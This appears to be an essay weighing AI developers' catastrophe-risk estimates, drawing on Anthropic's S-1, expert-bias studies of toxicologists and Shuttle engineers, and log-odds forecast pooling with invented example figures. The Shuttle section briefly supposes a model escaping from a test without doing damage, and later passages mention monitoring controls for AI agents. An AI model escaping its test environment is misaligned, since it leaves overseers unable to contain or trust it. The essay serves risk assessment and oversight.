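A company has a reason to play down the dangers of a product it sells. When warnings from Anthropic's staff overshadowed its plans to sell shares, the company stressed its "strongest safeguards", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the document the company had to file before the sale and concluded that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary business problem.

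The same filing can also support the other side. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), a warning few companies volunteer. The filing's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

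The length is weak evidence of candour. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words to list its risks. Readers also learn very little about how worried a company is from a long list without probabilities.

Critics see the warnings as marketing. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender calls them part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" and says they distract from environmental damage and exploited workers. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to evidence against their product by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies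 instead flood the debate with possible future risks.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that warnings about AI are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades, according to openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate. The history he cites is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, but they could still use it for publicity. A stronger objection is that the heads of Meta and Nvidia have mostly dismissed the risk of extinction, which is hard to explain if alarm sells AI so well.

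Alarm might also help established companies by bringing in rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The July letter asked for government action, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Critics can call that convenient, and the company can reply that slowing down alone would let a less careful rival take the lead. Axios described the AI companies in September 2026 as "in full panic" that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI. That makes alarm look like a poor strategy now, but companies could still have tried it and had it backfire.

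A company that follows its interests might exaggerate the distant danger of AI in general and minimise the danger of the model it is selling. Insiders' public statements fit that pattern, but they would also fit it if everyone were honest, because future systems may well be more dangerous than today's. To tell whether self-interest is distorting the statements, researchers would need insiders' private estimates as well as their public ones. The Chicago hospice study had both for its doctors, but nobody seems to have done this for AI companies. For now, the incentive to reassure is clearest in risk reports about products already on sale, while the incentives behind forecasts for the decade could favour either overstating or understating the danger.

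### Toxicologists and their employers

Other technical professions offer comparisons that medicine can't. Toxicologists who judge whether chemicals are safe, for example, may work for chemical companies, universities or regulators. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises their 1992 survey, which included 170 American toxicologists (Neil then published as Kraus). Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. They were somewhat more confident than the others in animal tests generally, but less confident when a test had found that a chemical caused cancer.

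The British survey by Slovic and colleagues, which 312 toxicologists answered, repeated these questions.

| Share who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals' reactions to a chemical reliably predict humans' (Britain) | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |
| A chemical shown to cause cancer in animals will cause it in humans (Britain) | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| The same (United States) | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |

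It looks bad to trust a test until the result is unwelcome. Some of the drop in trust has a respectable reason, since 85.5% of the British toxicologists thought animal studies overestimate cancer risks because some effects occur only at high doses. But that doesn't explain why the drop was largest among those working in industry.

Pay may not explain it either. British academics were also much more likely than industry toxicologists to see at least a moderate risk in alcohol and suntanning, which presumably had little to do with most of the companies' products. Perhaps industry attracts people who worry less about all kinds of risks. Women also rated nearly every hazard as riskier than men did, and they made up 38% of the academics but 23% of the industry group. In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues again found that technical judgments varied with employer, gender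 and general outlook, this time among toxicologists in Canada.

Experts were overconfident as a group. Two-thirds of the British toxicologists believed that experts could estimate chemical risks reasonably accurately, but when the group judged four animal studies of one chemical, only 8 of the 312 agreed with an official American panel on all four.

The public was no better a guide, since fewer than a quarter of a national sample in the American research recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical doesn't make a person likely to get cancer. Academic toxicologists are a better comparison because they know the subject and have no product to defend. AI has a similar group, but that group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was no higher than company researchers'.

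### Nuclear waste in the American West

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and waste. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories.

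The same scientists apparently appear in Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report on Colorado and New Mexico, where the federal government had large nuclear facilities. Sandia National Laboratories, a government nuclear laboratory, paid for the report. About 25% of the scientists saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in storing nuclear waste permanently, compared with 56% of the public. State legislators (27%) and members of business associations (35%) gave answers similar to the scientists', though few of them can have known much about radiation, so the scientists' knowledge may not explain why they saw less risk than the public.

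Field of research makes a difference here, much as specialty does in medicine. This suggests that a panel of only machine learning engineers could share an outlook even if none of them worked for an AI developer. But neither the nuclear survey nor the toxicologist surveys can show which group was right.

### Engineers, managers and the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle's record comes closer to showing whose risk estimates were right. Challenger broke apart in 1986 on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He also collected estimates of how likely the main engines were to fail.

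| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers presumably knew the engines best, yet their estimate was at least a hundred times lower than the independent engineer's. Feynman made his own estimate from the test record, which showed about 16 serious engine failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He allowed for one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, the equivalent of 500 flights for one engine. That gave a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting known problems that had not been solved.

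*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) cites a later NASA analysis that put the true risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. By those figures, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about eight times too low and the managers' estimate about 8,000 times too low.

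The engineers may have done better than that. If the risk was 1 in 12 on every flight, the chance that the first 24 would all return safely was only about one in eight. The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that a study soon after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78. If that is right, the engineers were nearly right too. The managers were far too optimistic on either figure.

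So an organisation's official estimate can be far below what its own technical staff believe. Medicine has no close parallel, because a surgeon's forecast doesn't pass through layers of management. An AI company's risk report may, so it is worth knowing whose estimate it contains.

NASA had feedback before the accident and misread it. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber sealing rings in the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk fell substantially only after accidents had exposed its main causes. AI developers could misread feedback in the same way if a model escaped from a test without doing damage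 and staff took this as a sign of safety.

Benjamin and colleagues also compared the true risk of several technologies with the known risk, meaning the risk from causes that engineers already understood. Just before the Challenger accident, the space shuttle's true risk was about five times its known risk. The ratio was about 3 for early Atlas rockets, 10 for early Soyuz-type rockets, and 4 to 10 for nuclear reactors. For Delta rockets it was about 1, because their designers had started from an older rocket and replaced its unreliable parts.

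Surgeons, by contrast, overestimate deaths. This is probably because surgery is an old practice and surgeons know how it can kill patients, while the first engineers to fly a new machine can count only the failures they have thought of. Like Delta, each AI model builds on an earlier one, but new abilities can bring new ways to fail. These ratios are therefore a reason to suspect that a risk estimate built from a list of known dangers is too low, but they don't justify multiplying it by five.

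### Which findings carry over

The medical findings about people judging their own work, or failing to account for what they never see, apply best to AI companies, while the findings that depend on counted outcomes apply least well.

| Medical finding | How well it transfers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings can be nearly worthless, even from experienced specialists | Well | Developers assess safeguards they built, and some failures leave no trace |
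| People misjudge outcomes they don't see | Well | Anthropic's missing filters caused an error of this kind |
| Confidence and long experience are poor guides to accuracy | Well | Models change quickly and no catastrophe has tested anyone's judgment |
| Specialists lean towards the treatments they provide | Partly | Toxicologists' views vary with employer, but company and academic AI researchers gave the same median risk |
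| Doctors rank risks better than they estimate their level | Partly | Insiders can compare models side by side, but only by test results |
| Feedback may improve forecasts | Partly | It can help with capabilities and common failures, not with catastrophes |
| Doctors would tell patients something more hopeful than they believe | Partly | NASA's managers and engineers differed enormously, but nobody has compared AI insiders' private and public estimates |
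| Payment changes what doctors do | Partly | The sums are larger in AI, but both reassurance and alarm may pay |
| Adding a risk score improves doctors' judgment | Poorly | Nobody can build or test a score for an event that has never happened |
| Doctors overestimate small treatment benefits | Poorly | The doctors were guessing at published figures, and AI risk has none |
| Surgeons expect too many deaths | Poorly | Surgery has known dangers, while engineers have often underestimated new machines |

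## How much weight to give a developer's estimate

Suppose a developer's staff estimate a 2% chance that their newest model will contribute to a particular catastrophe within a year. This figure and the other AI risk estimates in the worked examples below are invented. A reader could accept the 2% because insiders know the most, raise it because insiders are optimistic, or lower it because they exaggerate the risk. The reader could also ignore who made the estimate and examine the argument for it.

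### Taking the insiders' word for it

The case for deference looks strongest when someone else doubts the developer. If a friend who had read about AI for two hours said the developer was wrong, most of us would hardly change our minds. The developer's staff have spent years with these models and can see records that the friend can't. Our own two hours of reading deserve no more weight than the friend's. If we dismiss insiders as biased, we should be able to explain why we are less biased.

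The main objection is that somebody has to decide who the experts are. Most American philosophers of religion believe in God, but most philosophers don't. The specialists have thought harder about the question, but believers may be more likely to choose that specialty. A reader who wants an expert opinion on AI can choose insiders, academics, safety specialists or superforecasters, whose estimates differ enormously. If the reader has already seen the estimates, it is easy to choose the group that gives the answer they wanted.

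A stricter rule is to defer only to people who have a good record in the exact domain, or whose field selects strongly for being right. Mathematicians meet this standard because others can check their proofs. Insiders may meet it on some questions about what models can do, but they don't meet it on catastrophe, where nobody has a record and companies hire people to build models, not to forecast disasters. Superforecasters don't clearly meet it either. They badly underestimated AI's test scores, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about as accurate as domain experts overall.

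This rule may be too strict to be useful. Forecasting an AI catastrophe takes knowledge of engineering, regulation and how people will use the technology, and nobody has a proven record in all three. If no one qualifies as an expert, neither does the reader, so the rule doesn't justify readers in trusting their own guesses.

### Raising the estimate

Surgeons underestimated the risk of leaks from joins they had just made, NASA's managers were far too optimistic about the Shuttle, and Anthropic later raised its own rating of the risk from weapons. These cases suggest treating a developer's risk estimate as a minimum.

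Governments already adjust some estimates this way. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias assumes that people who appraise public projects tend to be too optimistic, and tells them to adjust their estimates of cost, benefit and duration explicitly. It gives standard percentages to add to costs and timetables when they lack better data. Because the adjustment applies to everyone, nobody has to accuse a particular official of wishful thinking.

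But the Treasury bases its adjustments on data from past projects, and there is no comparable set of AI catastrophes. Developers could also offset a fixed adjustment, for example by halving their estimates if they knew regulators would double them.

### Lowering the estimate

People who think insiders exaggerate usually mean the frightening forecasts for the decade, not the reassuring risk reports. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that the danger may be real and the warnings sincere, but thinks they still help sell the product, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation should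 also be able to handle everyday tasks such as answering email.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that Dario Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity as early as October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Alexander also cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or higher.

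This is good evidence that the leaders believe what they say, and that outsiders with nothing to sell often agree with them. But sincere people can be badly wrong, so it isn't evidence that the leaders are right.

Alexander's reply doesn't refute Serazio's version, since a sincere warning can still sell a product. But Serazio's version gives us little reason to lower the estimate. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, we learn little from the warning and should rely more on other estimates, but we shouldn't conclude that the danger is smaller than we thought before we heard it. The same applies to reassurance that a company would give regardless. A suspected motive is therefore a reason to give an estimate less weight, but it justifies correcting the number only if we also know which way the motive distorts it and by how much.

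### Two corrections from the same profession

We can try to correct the developer's 2% using calibration ratios from medicine. Dividing a forecast by the forecaster's calibration ratio gives the corrected figure.

If insiders err as the Dutch surgeons did on leaks (7.8% expected, 13.6% observed), the ratio of expected to observed risk is 0.57, and the corrected risk for a 2% estimate is 2% / 0.57, or about 3.5%. If they err as the Minneapolis heart surgeons did on deaths within 30 days, the ratio is 1.64, and the corrected risk is about 1.2%. The first correction raises the estimate and the second lowers it, leaving corrected risks that differ by a factor of nearly three.

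Choosing a narrower group of doctors doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues describe a study at a single German hospital where the surgeons' ratio was 1.29 for planned operations and 0.79 for emergencies. Those ratios would correct a developer's 2% estimate to 1.6% or 2.5%. Choosing between them requires knowing whether releasing an AI model is more like a planned operation or an emergency, and nobody can answer that with data. Medicine therefore provides no single correction factor for AI developers.

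Researchers correct forecasts in areas where they can measure the errors. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) describes corrections that depend on both the direction and the size of a forecaster's bias. We don't know the direction or the size of the bias in forecasts of AI catastrophe.

Even a well-measured correction can cause trouble when applied to every number a person gives. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, report a mathematical result that casts doubt on the whole practice. Part of the problem is that the correction that raises 2% to 3.5% would raise 60% to an impossible 105%. We can avoid this by correcting the odds instead (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), but then the corrected chances of separate events no longer add up to the corrected chance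 that one of them happens. Suppose a developer gives a 2% chance to each of ten kinds of disaster, only one of which can happen, and so 20% to the group. Correcting the odds for the surgeons' error on leaks raises each 2% to about 3.7%, for a total of 37%, but the same correction applied to the 20% gives 32%.

### Averaging an insider with an outsider

A reader can combine the developer's estimate with someone else's instead of correcting it. Suppose the developer puts a risk at 2% and a well-informed outsider puts it at 10%. The ordinary average is 6%, but it barely reflects differences between small probabilities. If the developer had said 0.02%, a hundred times less, the average would fall only to about 5%.

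Forecasting researchers often average log-odds instead. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

To combine two estimates, we give the insider a weight w between 0 and 1 and the outsider the rest:

combined log-odds = w × insider's log-odds + (1 − w) × outsider's log-odds

The insider's estimate of 2% has log-odds of ln(0.02 / 0.98), or −3.892, and the outsider's estimate of 10% has log-odds of −2.197. With equal weights, the combined log-odds is −3.045. Converting this back to a probability with 1 / (1 + e^−L), where L is the log-odds, gives about 4.5%. If the insider gets three-quarters of the weight, the combined log-odds is −3.468 and the probability is about 3.0%.

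The equal-weight result is easy to check without logarithms. A 2% chance means odds of 1 to 49, and a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The square root of 49 × 9 is 21, and odds of 1 to 21 mean a 1 in 22 chance.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why log-odds are a natural scale. If two people start from the same probability and then see different evidence, the change in each person's log-odds measures the strength of that person's evidence. The average of their log-odds is the log-odds a third person would reach if they started from the same probability and saw evidence of average strength.

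The reader can also correct the insider's figure first and then average.

| Insider's 2% | On its own | Equal weights with 10% | Three-quarters weight on the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected for surgeons' error on deaths | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Uncorrected | 2.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Corrected for surgeons' error on leaks | 3.5% | 6.0% | 4.6% |

The averages range from 2.1% to 6.0%, so the reader's choices of correction and weight change the answer by a factor of about three. The choice of outsider can matter more. Replacing the outsider who said 10% with one who says 0.5% lowers the equal-weight average of the uncorrected figure from 4.5% to 1.0%. Readers should therefore choose their outsiders and weights before they look at the numbers.

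Averaging log-odds has a weakness too, because one wildly overconfident person can change the result a lot. The equal-weight log-odds average of the Shuttle engineers' 1 in 100 and their managers' 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 3,100, much further from the truth than the engineers' figure. The ordinary average, about 1 in 200, would have been closer. A reader who knew that managers were under pressure to keep flying should have given their figure little or no weight.

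### When two estimates share evidence

No averaging rule is right in every case, because the right way to combine two people's estimates depends on how they reached them. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out which rule suits which situation.

The ordinary average is correct when the two estimates describe alternative cases and we don't know which one applies. Suppose the insider assumes that the filters run on every platform and estimates 2%, while the outsider assumes that they don't and estimates 10%. If the two cases are equally likely, the risk is 6%.

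It is different when two people have evidence about the same case. Say two reviewers both start at 1% and both end at 10%. If they read the same risk report and nothing else, the second reviewer adds no information, and the combined estimate should stay at 10%. But perhaps one reviewer studied the model's behaviour and the other inspected the company's security, and they found separate reasons for concern. Then the combined risk should be higher than either reviewer's figure. If π is the probability they both started from, and o₁ and o₂ are the odds they ended with, the formula is:

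combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

Here the odds are 1/9 × 1/9 × 99, or 1.22, a probability of 55%. The formula assumes that both reviewers are well calibrated and that, if we knew whether the catastrophe would happen, we would learn nothing more about one reviewer's findings from the other's.

So the same pair of reports can justify an estimate of 10% or 55%, depending on how much the reviewers' evidence overlaps. Leaving out the last part of the formula is an even worse mistake. Both reviewers began by thinking the catastrophe unlikely, and multiplying their odds alone counts that starting point twice. The result is odds of 1/81, or about 1.2%, which is far below both reviewers' estimates.

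In practice, forecasters' information usually overlaps only in part, and by an unknown amount. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) shows that how far to push an average forecast towards 0% or 100% depends on how much information the forecasters share. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that the push should shrink as they share more, and that the combined forecast should sometimes be less extreme than the average.

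People who study AI risk read the same risk reports, look at the same test results and often know one another. If ten commentators say 2% because a developer said 2%, a reader who averages all eleven estimates has consulted only one source. Widespread deference therefore leaves fewer independent estimates to combine. Averaging log-odds with weights that add up to 1 is a cautious choice when we can't measure how much the evidence overlaps, though it will be too cautious if the evidence was independent.

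### Examining the argument

All these calculations take the developer's 2% as given. A reader could instead examine how the developer arrived at it and whether each step holds up, as METR did with Anthropic's section on automated research. This is useful because whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it or what they are paid. It also makes sense to learn what procedure people used before asking how they are biased, because a procedure may work well for one question and badly for another.

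Governments have another reason to want the arguments behind an estimate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government wants to stop companies from releasing open models, for instance, it owes an explanation to those who lose by the ban, and citing a respected insider's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one.

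But hardly any readers can do the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside experts evaluate developers' systems and verify their safety claims, with secure access to non-public information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and recommends placing evaluators inside the companies continuously, with the same access as staff who do similar work. They would examine at least the models' alignment and the monitoring and security controls for AI agents that the company uses internally. An evaluator in that position might have noticed Anthropic's missing filters.

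But outside evaluators need the developer's permission. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, and researchers who expose flaws risk losing their accounts or even facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work. A reader who relies on an audit is also still deferring, but to the auditor instead of the developer. That is an improvement if the auditor has less at stake and a better record of finding faults, though both need checking.

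An audit can also discard useful knowledge. Nurses detected infections in newborns before they could explain how, and adding surgeons' unaided judgment to a risk score usually improved it slightly. An engineer who feels uneasy about a model but can't say why has no argument to audit. Ignoring that engineer would be foolish, particularly since the concern takes little effort to investigate.

### What exactly is the developer estimating?

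How much weight a developer's estimate deserves depends on the question, and a single risk report may answer several. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) similarly thinks that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, is well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but that some of his other claims fall outside his expertise.

Insiders deserve the most weight on what a model did in a test, because they were there and have the logs. The main risks are that they leave out an unwelcome result or misunderstand the test conditions, as Anthropic did when its supposedly isolated tests were connected to the internet. An outsider with access to the logs can usually settle a dispute, so there is little need to correct insiders' accounts or average them with other people's.

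Builders have a harder time judging how well their own safeguard works. They know its design better than anyone, but they are assessing their own work and may not see its failures. The case for raising an insider's risk estimate is strongest here, though we don't know by how much. Outsiders can also attack the safeguard and count how often they get through, and those results should count for more than the builders' confidence.

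Insiders have relevant knowledge about the likelihood of a catastrophe but no track record of predicting one, and the same is true of everybody else. Averaging estimates from different kinds of people therefore makes most sense for this question. Splitting the question up would be better still, because an insider may know whether a model can help design a pathogen but have no special knowledge of how many people would want to release one. A reader could then defer to the insider on the model's abilities and consult a terrorism researcher about the attackers.

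Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgment, and technical knowledge gives no one special authority to make it. Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

Medicine already separates the size of a risk from the decision to take it. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation carries a 2% risk of death, and knows more than the patient about what will happen without surgery. One patient may accept that risk to be free of severe pain, and another with the same pain may refuse because she has young children. The surgeon may think she is making a mistake, but can't operate without her consent.
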